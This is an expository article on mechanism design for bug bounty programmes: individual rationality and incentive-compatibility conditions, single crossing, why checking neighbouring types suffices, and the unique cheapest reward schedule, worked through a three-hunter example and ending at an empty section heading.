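# Incentive-compatible reward schedules for bounty hunters of differing skill

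## Bounties, hidden skill and the two conditions on a contract

A bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who find or report something it wants to know about. The best-known kind today pays for flaws in software. A company publishes a list of the systems outsiders may probe, the kinds of flaw it cares about and roughly what it pays for each, and outsiders decide whether to try. An incentive-compatible reward schedule is a list of tasks and payments under which each bounty hunter, acting in their own interest, picks the task the payer intended for someone of their skill. Such a schedule is hard to write because some hunters need much more effort than others for the same task, and the payer mostly cannot see the difference.

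### Who the hunters are, and what the payer can see

Organisations used to protect their systems mainly with their own staff, hired security services and the law. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study of how firms run bug bounty programmes, contrasts this with the newer practice of encouraging potential attackers to look for flaws. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* reports that by July 2019 platforms such as HackerOne, which hosts programmes for other firms, listed over 200 public programmes, and that hunters had found tens of thousands of flaws through HackerOne since 2013.

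Bounty hunters vary in skill. In CRN's *The Bug Bounty Business*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins described the platform's researchers, then just over 160,000, as a pyramid. Students hoping to start a career are near the bottom, and a few specialists who ignore easy flaws are at the top. About 12% earned $20,000 or more a year from bounties.

A payer would have trouble inferring hunters' skill from their earnings. In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, Hata, Guo and Babar gathered the public credits of 82 programmes up to August 2015. They manually merged more than 6,400 names and accounts, many of them variants of one another, into 2,504 distinct people. About 60% had earned exactly one bounty, while the most active fifth had collected 64% of all bounties. One bounty is very little evidence of skill, since a brilliant hunter who took part once and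 a beginner who got lucky could each have earned just one.

Cost is harder still to observe. The same researchers surveyed seven active hunters. Those who worked across many programmes put the average time to find and report a bug at half a day or less, while those who stuck to one or two large projects mostly said a day to a week. One respondent spent only a few hours in person but left computers running for days or weeks. Seven replies are too few to support an estimate, but they show what the payer cannot see. A finished report describes a flaw without recording the hours, machines and failed attempts behind it, and a hunter who hopes for a higher reward has reason to exaggerate the work.

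Platforms reduce this ignorance. According to Bugcrowd's *Guide to Working with Hackers* (2025), the company vets every hunter, tracks past performance and uses the results to match hunters with jobs. Bugcrowd is describing its own product, but a long record surely narrows the range of skills that a hunter could plausibly have. Hidden skill is therefore a matter of degree. A payer can sort hunters by their records, but the same problem remains, on a smaller scale, among hunters whose records look alike.

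### Hidden skill is not hidden effort

Economists distinguish between two kinds of things a payer may be unable to observe. Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes adverse selection as the problem of getting people to share private information honestly, and moral hazard as the problem of getting them to carry out actions that others cannot easily monitor. In a bounty programme, adverse selection concerns what a hunter is like before any work starts, and moral hazard concerns how hard the hunter then works.

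*Hackers' Self-Selection in Crowdsourced Bug Bounty Programs* (2020) draws on the economics of employment to distinguish two effects of a pay scheme. The scheme may get more effort from the same workers, and it may also change which workers come forward, since more productive people tend to prefer variable pay to a fixed wage. If reports improve after bounties rise, the improvement alone does not show whether the same hunters worked harder or different hunters came forward.

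The basic theory isolates hidden skill by assuming away the effort problem. The payer can check whether a hunter has completed a task and how difficult it was, and pays only on completion, but does not know how much the task cost the hunter. These assumptions fit a commissioned job, such as testing a specified component to a specified depth, better than an open search, in which a hunter may work for a week and find nothing. Payment that depends on a finding therefore needs separate treatment.

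### Types, contracts and menus

The principal is the party that sets the terms. Each hunter has a type, their privately known skill, ranging from 1 (most skilled) to J (least skilled). The principal does not know any particular hunter's type but knows the share f_j of type j in the population, perhaps from experience with earlier hunters.

In the model, more skilled hunters have lower costs. The cost function C_j(α) is the amount of money that would just compensate type j for completing a task of difficulty α, including time, equipment and the other work the hunter gives up. A hunter who does nothing bears no cost, so C_j(0) = 0. Cost rises with difficulty, and any task of positive difficulty costs a lower-numbered type less than a higher-numbered one. The cost function can also reflect motives other than money. Several hunters surveyed by Hata and colleagues said they cared about reputation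 or about making a product safer, and a hunter who values the credit for a finding in effect has a lower cost.

A contract is a pair (α_j, r_j): a task of difficulty α_j, and the reward r_j for completing it. The menu is the full list of contracts, with one meant for each type, and any hunter may choose any one of them. That freedom is the whole difficulty. The principal may write "for experts" beside a contract but has no means of enforcing it. A hunter of type j who takes the contract meant for type j ends up with the surplus

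U_j = r_j − C_j(α_j).

A hunter may also refuse every contract and take the outside option, whose value is usually set to zero. This is harmless if every type has the same alternative, because the principal can add its value to every reward and nothing else changes. It is less harmless if skilled hunters have better alternatives, and one respondent in that survey said that selling flaws on black or grey markets was an option.

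### The two conditions

For the menu to work as the principal intends, two things have to hold. The first is individual rationality, or IR: each type does at least as well accepting its own contract as refusing all of them. With an outside option of zero, that means

r_j − C_j(α_j) ≥ 0 for every j.

The second is incentive compatibility, or IC: each type does at least as well with its own contract as with any other on the menu. In symbols,

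r_j − C_j(α_j) ≥ r_k − C_j(α_k) for every j and k.

The cost term on the right-hand side is C_j(α_k), not C_k(α_k), because a hunter of type j who takes type k's contract receives k's reward and does k's task at j's own cost. For example, an expert who takes a beginner's job receives the beginner's reward but finishes faster than a beginner would.

With J types there are J IR conditions and J(J − 1) IC conditions, which makes J² in all, or nine for three types and a hundred for ten. The shares f_j appear in none of them, so the share of experts affects which tasks the principal would like to assign but not whether a given menu satisfies IR and IC. Both conditions allow ties. By convention, a hunter who is indifferent between two contracts takes the intended one, and in practice a few more dollars on that contract would usually break the tie.

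### Why one contract per type is enough

Real programmes have long reward tables, bonuses for repeat hunters and some haggling over severity, but the revelation principle lets a principal consider only menus with one contract for each type when asking which outcomes are possible. Under any programme, if each type of hunter behaves in the way that serves it best, type j ends up doing some task and receiving some payment. The principal can offer these pairs, one per type, as a new menu. If type j preferred type k's pair, it could have had that pair under the old programme by behaving as type k did, and would have done so already. The new menu therefore satisfies IC and leads to the same tasks and payments as the old programme. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out a general version of this proof and traces the first form of the principle to Allan Gibbard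 in 1973. It also notes that the principle shows that honest choice is one equilibrium, and there may be others. If hunters come back, the principal must also stick to the menu, because a hunter who expects a low-cost reputation to bring lower offers next year has a reason to hide its low cost now.

The menu can also be written as a posted bounty table that pays r_j for difficulty α_j and nothing for difficulties not on the list. *Review Notes* (Gitmez and Takala, 2015), a set of teaching notes on a buyer who does not know a supplier's costs, compares the menu with this kind of schedule, which promises a set payment to anyone who delivers a given quantity. The menu is easier to work with because it has only J pairs to choose, whereas the set of possible schedules contains every function of difficulty.

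### Where the theory comes from

Economists call this way of sorting people by their own choices screening, and they developed it for problems outside software. Rochet and Stole, in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, credit the basic method to Mirrlees (1971), *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*. In that paper people differ in skill, the government taxes income as the most reliable sign of what they could earn, and a tax that made everyone equal would discourage the able from working. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, applied the idea to a seller who knows the distribution of buyers' tastes but not the taste of any particular buyer. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, extended it to quantity discounts. They also note that their model applies unchanged to an employer who pays workers by output and cannot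 see what the output costs them, which is essentially the bounty problem. In Baron and Myerson (1982), *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, the regulator must leave the firm a profit of at least zero (IR) and give it no reason to misstate its costs (IC).

### Three hunters, and why paying each its cost fails

Most of what follows uses an example with three hunters, one of each type. Each unit of difficulty costs hunter 1 $1,000, hunter 2 $2,000 and hunter 3 $3,000, so a task of difficulty α costs hunter j C_j(α) = jα, with all money in thousands of dollars. The principal wants hunter 1 to do a task of difficulty 10, hunter 2 one of difficulty 6 and hunter 3 one of difficulty 2.

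The obvious schedule pays each hunter exactly what the task costs that hunter:

- hunter 1: 1 × 10 = 10
- hunter 2: 2 × 6 = 12
- hunter 3: 3 × 2 = 6

The total is 28, and a principal who could see the types and hold each hunter to the assigned task could not get the work done for less. All three IR conditions hold, with equality. But the principal cannot hold anyone to anything, so what counts is the surplus that each hunter would get from each contract on the list:

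| | Difficulty 10, reward 10 | Difficulty 6, reward 12 | Difficulty 2, reward 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Hunter 2 | −10 | 0 | 2 |
| Hunter 3 | −20 | −6 | 0 |

Hunter 1 can do the middle task for 6 and collect 12, a gain of 6, whereas the hard task brings no gain. Hunter 1 therefore takes hunter 2's contract. Hunter 2 likewise takes hunter 3's contract, for a gain of 2, and only hunter 3 does the intended job. The principal pays 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 for 10 units of difficulty instead of the planned 28 for 18, so each unit costs 2.4 rather than about 1.6. Worse, nobody does the hard task, which may have been the reason for running the programme.

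Asking the hunters about their costs would not help. If the principal asks each one to state a cost per unit and promises the matching task with a bounty that exactly covers that cost, hunter 1 says "two" and gets the middle contract again, with a surplus of 6. Similarly, if the seller in Mussa and Rosen's paper tries to charge each kind of buyer the full value of the quality meant for them, the keener buyers take the cheaper version.

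Myerson gives an example of a plan that looks fairer than paying exactly the stated cost but also rewards lying. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, each with even odds. A mediator proposes a price halfway between the two stated values whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 or $50, for an average of $30. If the same seller claims $80, the object sells half the time, at $90, for an average of $45.

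Since the hunters' tasks are fixed, only the rewards can change, and the lowest rewards that satisfy all nine conditions are 18, 14 and 6. In the table, three of the six IC conditions fail, each because a hunter gains by taking a task meant for someone less skilled. This suggests that the extra money has to go to the more skilled hunters. No hunter gains by taking a harder task than their own, since hunter 3 would lose 20 on the hardest task and hunter 2 would lose 10.

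## Why checking neighbouring types is enough

The number of IC conditions grows from six for three types to 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred, but most are redundant if the hunters' costs differ in a regular way. The principal then only has to make sure that no hunter prefers the contract of a type next to them in the skill ranking, which leaves 18 conditions for ten types and 198 for a hundred. This is not obvious, since an expert who doesn't want to swap with the next-best hunter might still prefer a beginner's contract.

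### Single crossing

The regularity that makes it work is single crossing: any given increase in difficulty costs a less skilled type more than a more skilled one. With finitely many types this means that, for any two difficulties α > α' and any neighbouring types j and j+1,

C_{j+1}(α) − C_{j+1}(α') > C_j(α) − C_j(α').

We only need to state the cost condition for neighbouring types. If a step up in difficulty costs type 3 more than type 2, and type 2 more than type 1, then it costs type 3 more than type 1.

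For a linear cost, C_j(α) = c_j α, each side of the condition is a unit cost multiplied by the same increase in difficulty, so the condition reduces to c_{j+1} > c_j. The three hunters in the running example satisfy it because their unit costs are $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. Going from difficulty 2 to difficulty 6 costs $4,000 for hunter 1, $8,000 for hunter 2 and $12,000 for hunter 3.

Being cheaper at every task does not guarantee single crossing. Suppose a task of difficulty 2 costs an expert 1 and a beginner 5, while a task of difficulty 6 costs the expert 9 and the beginner 10. The expert is cheaper at both, yet moving from difficulty 2 to 6 adds 8 to the expert's cost and only 5 to the beginner's. If the harder task pays 6 more, the beginner takes it and the expert takes the easier one.

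A hunter's indifference curve joins all combinations of difficulty and reward that leave that hunter equally well off. Under single crossing, a less skilled hunter's curve is steeper everywhere, so the curves of two different hunters meet at most once, which gives the property its name. Kartik and Kleiner (2024), in *Convex Choice*, describe it as roughly equivalent to "interval choice", which means that the types who find a given option best form an unbroken range. On a bounty menu, if types 3 and 5 both find the same contract best, type 4 does too. Gitmez and Takala stress that single crossing is a global property of the cost curves, and that this is why conditions between nearby types can guarantee those between distant ones.

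### Better hunters must get tasks at least as hard

Single crossing limits the tasks a principal can assign, whatever the rewards. Take any two types j and k, with j the more skilled. Type j must not prefer k's contract, and type k must not prefer j's:

r_j − C_j(α_j) ≥ r_k − C_j(α_k)

r_k − C_k(α_k) ≥ r_j − C_k(α_j).

Adding the two inequalities cancels both rewards and leaves

C_k(α_j) − C_k(α_k) ≥ C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_k).

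Suppose type j had the easier task, so α_j < α_k. Under single crossing, the step up from α_j to α_k costs type k more than type j, which contradicts the inequality just derived. So α_j ≥ α_k. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts*, use the same argument for a principal who buys goods from a supplier with one of finitely many cost levels.

The rewards cancel when two hunters' incentive constraints are added together, so no rewards can make both hunters keep their assigned tasks if the less skilled one is given the harder task. Suppose the principal wants hunter 1 to do a task of difficulty 4 and hunter 2, who is less skilled, to do one of difficulty 6. Hunter 1 would bear an extra cost of 2 by moving up from 4 to 6, so hunter 1 keeps the assigned task only if r_1 − r_2 is at least −2. Hunter 2 would save 4 by moving down from 6 to 4, so hunter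 2 keeps the assigned task only if r_1 − r_2 is at most −4. No rewards satisfy both conditions. For example, if the principal pays 3 more for the harder task, each hunter gains 1 by taking the other's contract.

Two hunters can have equal tasks, but then their rewards must also be equal, since both would take whichever contract paid more.

### From neighbours to everyone

Call an IC condition downward if it keeps a hunter from taking the contract of someone less skilled, and upward if it keeps a hunter from taking the contract of someone more skilled. (Authors who rank types by cost, as Francetich and Schipper do, use the two words the other way round.)

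Start with three consecutive types and the downward conditions. Type j does not prefer type j+1's contract, which means that

r_j − r_{j+1} ≥ C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_{j+1}).

Type j+1 does not prefer type j+2's contract:

r_{j+1} − r_{j+2} ≥ C_{j+1}(α_{j+1}) − C_{j+1}(α_{j+2}).

This inequality is about type j+1's costs, and the aim is to learn something about type j. Here the ordering of tasks comes in. Since α_{j+1} ≥ α_{j+2}, single crossing implies that the extra difficulty costs type j no more than it costs type j+1. The inequality therefore still holds with type j's costs on the right:

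r_{j+1} − r_{j+2} ≥ C_j(α_{j+1}) − C_j(α_{j+2}).

Adding this to type j's own condition cancels r_{j+1} and C_j(α_{j+1}), leaving

r_j − r_{j+2} ≥ C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_{j+2}),

so type j does not prefer type j+2's contract either. Put less formally, a premium large enough to keep a slower hunter on the harder of two tasks is more than large enough for a faster one.

The same step can be repeated down the ranking. Suppose type j does not prefer the contract of some less skilled type k. Type k does not prefer the contract of type k+1, and restating that condition in type j's costs gives

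r_k − r_{k+1} ≥ C_k(α_k) − C_k(α_{k+1}) ≥ C_j(α_k) − C_j(α_{k+1}).

Type j likes its own contract at least as much as type k's, and type k's at least as much as type k+1's, so type j does not prefer type k+1's contract to its own. Repeating this step from k = j+1 extends the result one type at a time up to type J.

The upward direction works in the same way with the inequalities reversed. Suppose type k does not prefer the contract of some more skilled type i, so that

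r_i − r_k ≤ C_k(α_i) − C_k(α_k).

Type i does not prefer the contract of type i−1, and the step from α_i up to α_{i−1} costs type k at least as much as it costs type i:

r_{i−1} − r_i ≤ C_i(α_{i−1}) − C_i(α_i) ≤ C_k(α_{i−1}) − C_k(α_i).

The sum of the two is type k's condition against type i−1, and the argument continues up to type 1.

The proof requires that a more skilled hunter's task be at least as hard as a less skilled hunter's, but the principal does not have to check this separately. By the argument of the previous section, the downward and upward conditions for each pair of neighbours together imply it.

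With tasks of difficulty 10, 6 and 2, hunter 1 stays with the hardest task only if r_1 − r_2 is at least 4, and hunter 2 avoids it only if r_1 − r_2 is at most 8. Similarly, r_2 − r_3 must lie between 8 and 12. Adding the two ranges puts r_1 − r_3 between 12 and 20. Comparing hunters 1 and 3 directly requires only that r_1 − r_3 lie between 8 and 24, so those conditions hold with at least 4 to spare at either end. There is 4 to spare at the lower end because moving from difficulty 2 to difficulty 6 raises hunter 2's cost by 8 but hunter 1's by only 4. The rewards 18, 14 and 6 have gaps of 4 and 8, the lowest values in the two neighbouring ranges, as the cheapest schedule for given tasks always does.

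When the tasks are in order of skill, single crossing ensures that the range of allowed reward gaps between each pair of neighbouring tasks is non-empty. The principal can then pick a reward for the easiest task, add a gap from each range in turn to set the others, and raise all the rewards by the same amount if some hunter would still refuse. Workable rewards therefore exist for a list of tasks exactly when the tasks are in order of skill.

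With linear costs, these ranges also mean that the pay for each extra unit of difficulty must lie between the unit costs of the two neighbouring types, so it falls as tasks get harder. In the example, it is between $2,000 and $3,000 a unit from difficulty 2 to 6, and between $1,000 and $2,000 from 6 to 10. The total reward still rises with difficulty. If the step from 6 to 10 paid more than $2,000 a unit, hunter 2 would take the hardest task.

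When neighbouring tasks are very close together, there is little room to set the reward. Francetich and Schipper study contracts in which payments, quantities and unit costs are all whole numbers. If the principal wants every type strictly to prefer its own contract, neighbouring quantities must differ by at least two units. If they differ by only one unit and unit costs are one apart, the reward gap would have to lie strictly between two consecutive whole numbers, so no whole-number gap works.

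Applied work uses the same reduction. *Contract-Theoretic Resource Allocation for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017) starts with N − 1 conditions for each infrastructure type and shows that the two conditions against its neighbours are enough. The chaining step also works without money. *Filling Positions Without Transfers* (2026) combines one type's condition against a second with the second's condition against a third, plus an ordering of the allocations, to get the first type's condition against the third.

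### How far the shortcut extends

The hunters in this model lie on a single line from most to least skilled. In *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, Carroll (2012) studied when the incentive conditions between nearby types imply all the others in much more general settings. In the basic version, a type is a list of values, one for each of finitely many outcomes, and the principal may assign each type a lottery over outcomes. The local conditions compare each type with every type in some small neighbourhood around it. If the set of possible types is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible types is also possible, the local conditions imply all the others. The result also holds with payments.

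The proof divides the straight line between two types into short steps and takes a weighted sum of the two conditions at each step. The method also works on the bounty menu. With tasks 6 and 2, hunter 2's condition is r_2 − r_3 − 8 ≥ 0 and hunter 3's is 12 − (r_2 − r_3) ≥ 0. Twice hunter 2's condition plus hunter 3's gives r_2 − r_3 − 4 ≥ 0, which is the condition for hunter 1 to prefer hunter 2's contract to hunter 3's. The weights 2 and 1 are hunter 1's distances in unit cost from hunter 3 and hunter 2, respectively. This argument uses an upward condition where the induction used the ordering of tasks.

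Carroll's theorem does not directly cover three hunters with gaps between them, because a set of three separate points is not convex. A small enough neighbourhood of any one hunter would contain nobody else, so the local conditions would require nothing. The finite model must instead define a neighbour as the next type in the ranking, however far away it is.

The local conditions must hold in both directions. No type should gain by imitating types close enough to it, and those nearby types should not gain by imitating it. Carroll gives the example of a rule that gives everyone whichever of two outcomes they like less. Almost every type is surrounded by types who get the same outcome, and the types on the boundary are indifferent between the two, so no type gains by imitating types close enough to it. But nearly everyone would gain by imitating someone further away. The rule fails the second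 condition because some types close to the boundary would gain by imitating the indifferent types on it.

Gaps between types can matter when people rank outcomes differently. Carroll's counterexample has four outcomes, a to d, and three people. Person 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, person 2 ranks them b, a, c, d, and person 3 ranks them d, b, a, c. Person 1 gets a or b with probability 1/4 each and c with probability 1/2. Person 2 gets b or c with equal odds, and person 3 gets a or d with equal odds. Nobody wants a neighbour's lottery, however strongly they feel about the outcomes. But if person 1 values a at 10, b at 2, c at 1 and d at 0, person 1 prefers person 3's lottery, which is worth 5, to their own, which is worth 3.5. This can happen because d jumps from last place to first between persons 2 and 3. Carroll proves that checking neighbours is enough when the rankings are single-crossing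 and each differs from the next by one swap of two consecutive outcomes.

Kartik and Kleiner give a simpler example in which checking neighbouring types is not enough. Types run from 0 to 1 and there are two options, A and B. Types strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 prefer B, and all others prefer A. A rule gives A to types up to 1/3 and B to everyone else. No type gains by imitating a type close by. But types from 2/3 upwards get B and prefer A, and the nearest type who gets A is at least a third of the scale away. Carroll shows that a similar construction produces a failure whenever the types who prefer one lottery to another fall into disconnected groups. This happens, for instance, when outcomes lie in a row and people report how much they value each one, with values that rise to a single favourite and then fall. If they report only their rankings, local conditions are enough.

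Kartik and Kleiner show that the shortcut depends on a property they call convex choice, which means that the types who strictly prefer a given option from any set of options form a convex set. Apart from a technical condition on indifferent types, convex choice is necessary and sufficient for local conditions along every straight line between two types to rule out all deviations along that line. Carroll's theorem for convex type sets follows as a special case. Single crossing guarantees convex choice when hunters differ in one skill, but convex choice may fail when they differ in several.

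### When the principal can ignore the upward conditions

Checking each type against its neighbours in both directions is enough to tell whether a given menu is incentive-compatible. Researchers have also studied which incentive conditions affect the menu a principal would choose, and found that the upward ones often make no difference.

If a skills test stops hunters from posing as more skilled than they are, the upward conditions disappear. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional incentive compatibility*, show that any assignment of tasks then becomes workable. Even the tasks 4, 6 and 2 are now possible, with rewards of 12, 14 and 6. Hunter 1 would get a surplus of 8 from either its own contract or hunter 2's. Hunter 2 gets 2 from its own contract and would get 4 from hunter 1's, but cannot pass the test for it.

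The principal will seldom want to use this freedom. If hunter 1's task rises from 4 to 6 and the reward from 12 to 14, hunter 1 still has a surplus of 8, so the principal gets two more units of difficulty for 2, exactly what they cost hunter 1. If those units were worth less than 2, the same two units from hunter 2 would not be worth the 4 they cost, and the principal would have set hunter 2 an easier task. Krähmer and Strausz prove more generally that dropping the upward conditions does not change the best achievable result if the tasks that a fully informed principal would choose are already in order of skill.

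Yang (2022), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, proves a similar theorem but keeps every downward condition, including those between distant types. Without the upward conditions, the tasks may be out of order, and then the induction fails. For example, with tasks 10, 2 and 6 and rewards 18, 10 and 18, hunter 1 gets 8 from either its own contract or hunter 2's, and hunter 2 gets 6 from either its own or hunter 3's. Both neighbouring downward conditions hold, but hunter 1 would get 12 from hunter 3's contract.

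Yang's theorem also needs a condition on the total gain from trade: if a larger allocation raises it for one type, it must do so for every higher type. This holds when a task is worth the same to the principal whoever does it. Yang gives an insurance example in which it fails, with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk customers. Low-risk customers value cover at 2 and cost nothing to serve, while high-risk customers value it at 3 and cost 4. An insurer that ignored the upward condition would sell cover to low-risk customers for 2 and pay high-risk customers 1 to stay away, for an average profit of 1/2. But the low-risk customers would take the payment too, and the insurer can earn at most zero using only cover and prices. A bounty programme that ran mainly to train beginners might have the same problem, because it would value a task less when an expert did it.

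The downward result also holds when participants compete. Yoon (2026) reports in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* that Moore proved it in 1984 for a single bidder with finitely many possible values, but left the case of many bidders open because they compete for one object, so each bidder's allocation limits the others'. Yoon proves that a seller earns no more when many bidders can only understate their values than when they can misstate them in either direction.

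Outside options can make the upward conditions matter again. Krähmer and Strausz consider a worker whose alternatives improve as costs fall, but more slowly as costs get lower. Such a worker has a reason to overstate costs, to get a higher payment, and a reason to understate them, to make the alternatives look better. In that setting the principal always does strictly better if workers cannot understate their costs, so the upward conditions constrain the menu. A bounty programme could face the same problem if less skilled hunters can credibly claim the black-market prices that only the best hunters would get.

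## The cheapest rewards and why they are unique

Suppose again that every hunter's outside option is zero, and that the principal has already chosen the tasks, with harder ones for more skilled hunters. Many reward schedules will keep every hunter on the intended task, but one costs less than all the others. The principal can find it by setting rewards in order of skill, starting with the least skilled hunter.

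### Working up from the weakest hunter

In the running example, the tasks have difficulty 10, 6 and 2. Hunter 3's cost for the easiest task is $6,000, so that is the lowest reward hunter 3 will accept for it.

A reward of 12 would cover hunter 2's cost, but hunter 2 can make a profit of 2 by taking hunter 3's contract, so the middle contract must pay at least 14. Hunter 1 could then make a profit of 8 by doing the middle task at a cost of 6, or a profit of 4 by doing the easiest task. The hardest contract must therefore pay 18 to give hunter 1 a profit of 8.

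For any number of types, the same steps give the minimal schedule, meaning the lowest rewards that satisfy every IR and IC condition for the given tasks:

r_J = C_J(α_J)

r_j = r_{j+1} + C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_{j+1}) for every j below J.

Each type's reward equals the next weaker type's reward plus the stronger type's cost of the extra difficulty. Hunter 1's cost rises by 4 when the difficulty goes from 6 to 10, so hunter 1 receives 4 more than hunter 2.

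A condition binds when it holds with equality. In this schedule, the weakest type's IR binds, and so does every other type's IC against the next weaker type. If any of these conditions did not bind, the principal could pay less.

The weakest type's IR must bind at the cheapest rewards. If the principal paid 20, 16 and 8, hunter 3 would have a surplus of 2. The principal could then cut all three rewards by 2, and no hunter would switch, because the gaps between the rewards would stay the same. Ray (2012) makes the same argument in the lecture notes *Microeconomics 2* for a seller who reduces every buyer's surplus by the same amount.

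To remove slack from an IC condition, the principal may have to cut several rewards together. Suppose the rewards for the hardest, middle and easiest contracts are 24, 16 and 6. Hunter 2 gets 4 from the middle contract and would get only 2 from the easiest, so the middle reward is higher than it needs to be. But if the principal cut that reward alone to 15, hunter 2 would get 3 from the middle contract and 4 from the hardest, and would switch to the hardest. The principal should instead cut the rewards of hunter 2 and everyone more skilled by the same amount, which gives 22, 14 and 6. Hunter 1's reward can then fall further, to 18. Maskin and Riley use a similar step to prove that each type's "local downward" condition binds, except that their seller raises the charge to one type of buyer and to every keener type by the same small amount.

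### Information rent

The surplus that a type keeps because the principal cannot see its skill is its information rent. Subtracting type j's own cost from both sides of the rule for r_j gives

U_j = r_{j+1} − C_j(α_{j+1}) = U_{j+1} + [C_{j+1}(α_{j+1}) − C_j(α_{j+1})].

Type j earns whatever the next weaker type earns, plus the amount by which it can do that type's task more cheaply. The weakest type earns nothing. Adding up the steps from type J to type j gives the closed form

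r_j = C_j(α_j) + Σ_{m=j+1}^{J} [C_m(α_m) − C_{m−1}(α_m)].

The first term is payment for the work, and the sum is the information rent. The sum's term for type m is how much less type m's task costs type m−1 than type m. In the example, hunter 1 does the middle task for 6 less than hunter 2, and hunter 2 does the easiest task for 2 less than hunter 3. Hunter 1's rent is therefore 6 + 2 = 8, and hunter 2's is 2.

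*Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for a different kind of bounty hunter. The hunters in its model earn rewards for finding people who pose as many users to collect more than their share of an airdrop, a free distribution of crypto tokens.

The rents total 10, so the principal pays 38, compared with 28 if the principal could see each hunter's type and hold hunters to their tasks. The principal gets all 18 units of difficulty at about 2.1 a unit, still less than the 2.4 a unit that results from offering each hunter only the cost of the intended task.

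A type's own task does not appear in its rent. If the principal raises hunter 1's task from 10 to 12, hunter 1's reward rises by 2, which is exactly the extra cost, and nobody else's reward changes. Raising the weakest hunter's task changes every reward. If hunter 3's task goes from 2 to 3, the rewards become:

- hunter 3: 3 × 3 = 9
- hunter 2: 9 + 2 × (6 − 3) = 15
- hunter 1: 15 + 1 × (10 − 6) = 19

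The total payment rises from 38 to 43. Hunter 3's additional work accounts for 3 of the extra 5, and the other 2 goes to hunters 1 and 2, whose tasks have not changed. Their rewards rise because hunter 3's contract has become more attractive to hunter 2, and hunter 2's higher reward makes the middle contract more attractive to hunter 1.

### Checking the other conditions

The principal built the schedule from only three of the nine conditions, so the rest need checking. The surplus that each hunter would get from each contract is as follows:

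| | Difficulty 10, reward 18 | Difficulty 6, reward 14 | Difficulty 2, reward 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hunter 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunter 3 | −12 | −4 | 0 |

No hunter can do better by choosing a contract meant for another, so all six IC conditions hold. Two hold with equality because hunter 1 is indifferent between the first two contracts and hunter 2 is indifferent between the last two. The other four hold strictly. Each hunter's payoff is at least zero, so the three IR conditions hold too.

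The upward conditions hold in general because of single crossing. The gap between the rewards of types j and j+1 equals the cost of the extra difficulty to type j. That cost is at least as high for type j+1, so type j+1 gains nothing by moving up to type j's difficulty. Once the conditions between neighbours hold in both directions, all the others follow by the chaining argument.

IR for the better types then follows from their option of taking the weakest type's contract. By IC, type j earns at least r_J − C_j(α_J). Since r_J = C_J(α_J),

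U_j ≥ r_J − C_j(α_J) = C_J(α_J) − C_j(α_J).

The right-hand side is at least zero if C_j(α_J) ≤ C_J(α_J), that is, if type j can do the weakest type's task at no greater cost than the weakest type can. Francetich and Schipper (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Discrete Screening* by comparing each type with the next weaker one. Each type could take the next weaker type's contract and earn more from it than that type does, so surplus rises with skill.

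The cost ordering holds automatically if every hunter's cost starts at zero and single crossing applies from there, but a fixed cost can break it. Suppose hunter 1 needs a $9,000 software licence to do any task, while hunters 2 and 3 use free tools. Hunter 1 would pay for the licence under every contract, so the expense doesn't affect which contract hunter 1 likes best, and all six IC conditions still hold. But hunter 1's total cost for the hardest task is now 19, so hunter 1 would refuse every contract at a reward of 18, and the principal would have to pay 19.

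*Extremal Incentive Compatible Transfers* (Kos and Messner, 2008) gives a more general condition that also allows for different outside options. Checking one type's IR is enough if, on every contract, that type would gain the least of all types compared with refusing. With the licence, hunter 3 no longer meets this condition, because hunter 1 would lose 5 on hunter 3's contract while hunter 3 breaks even.

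### Why no other schedule is as cheap

Cutting any one of these rewards would make some hunter refuse or switch, but this alone does not rule out a cheaper schedule that changes several rewards at once, perhaps raising one and lowering two. An induction from the weakest type upwards rules out all cheaper schedules.

Take any list of rewards s_1, …, s_J that satisfies every IR and IC condition for the same tasks. The weakest type's IR requires s_J ≥ C_J(α_J), and the right-hand side is r_J. Now suppose that s_{j+1} ≥ r_{j+1} for some type j+1. Type j's IC condition against type j+1 gives

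s_j ≥ s_{j+1} + C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_{j+1}) ≥ r_{j+1} + C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_{j+1}) = r_j.

So s_j ≥ r_j, and repeating the step shows that every reward on the other list is at least as high as the corresponding one in the minimal schedule. In the example, every workable list pays hunter 1 at least 18, hunter 2 at least 14 and hunter 3 at least 6. The argument does not use single crossing, which matters only for showing that the minimal schedule works.

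Uniqueness takes one more line. The average bill per hunter under the other list exceeds the minimal one by

Σ_j f_j (s_j − r_j),

where f_j is the share of type j in the population. No term in this sum is negative. If the two bills are equal, every term must be zero, and since every share is positive, s_j = r_j for every type. Luo and colleagues prove uniqueness in the same way, with exactly one hunter of each type, so that the bill is a plain sum.

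Uniqueness depends on every type counting in the bill. If the principal is certain that nobody of type 1 exists, the reward for difficulty 10 can be anything from 18 to 22 without changing what the principal expects to pay or what hunters 2 and 3 do. The minimal schedule still has the lowest reward at each difficulty, but other schedules have the same expected bill.

Because each reward is as low as it can be, the principal never has to choose between paying one type less and paying another type less, and so can find the rewards without knowing the share of each type. If experts became twice as common, the total bill would change but the cheapest rewards for the same tasks would not. Chung and Olszewski (2007), in *A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence*, point out that the principal can therefore solve the problem in two steps, first finding the cheapest payments for each possible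 assignment of tasks and then choosing among the assignments. They prove that a set of payments that is lowest for every type at once exists even when the types have no natural ranking.

### Ties and broken promises

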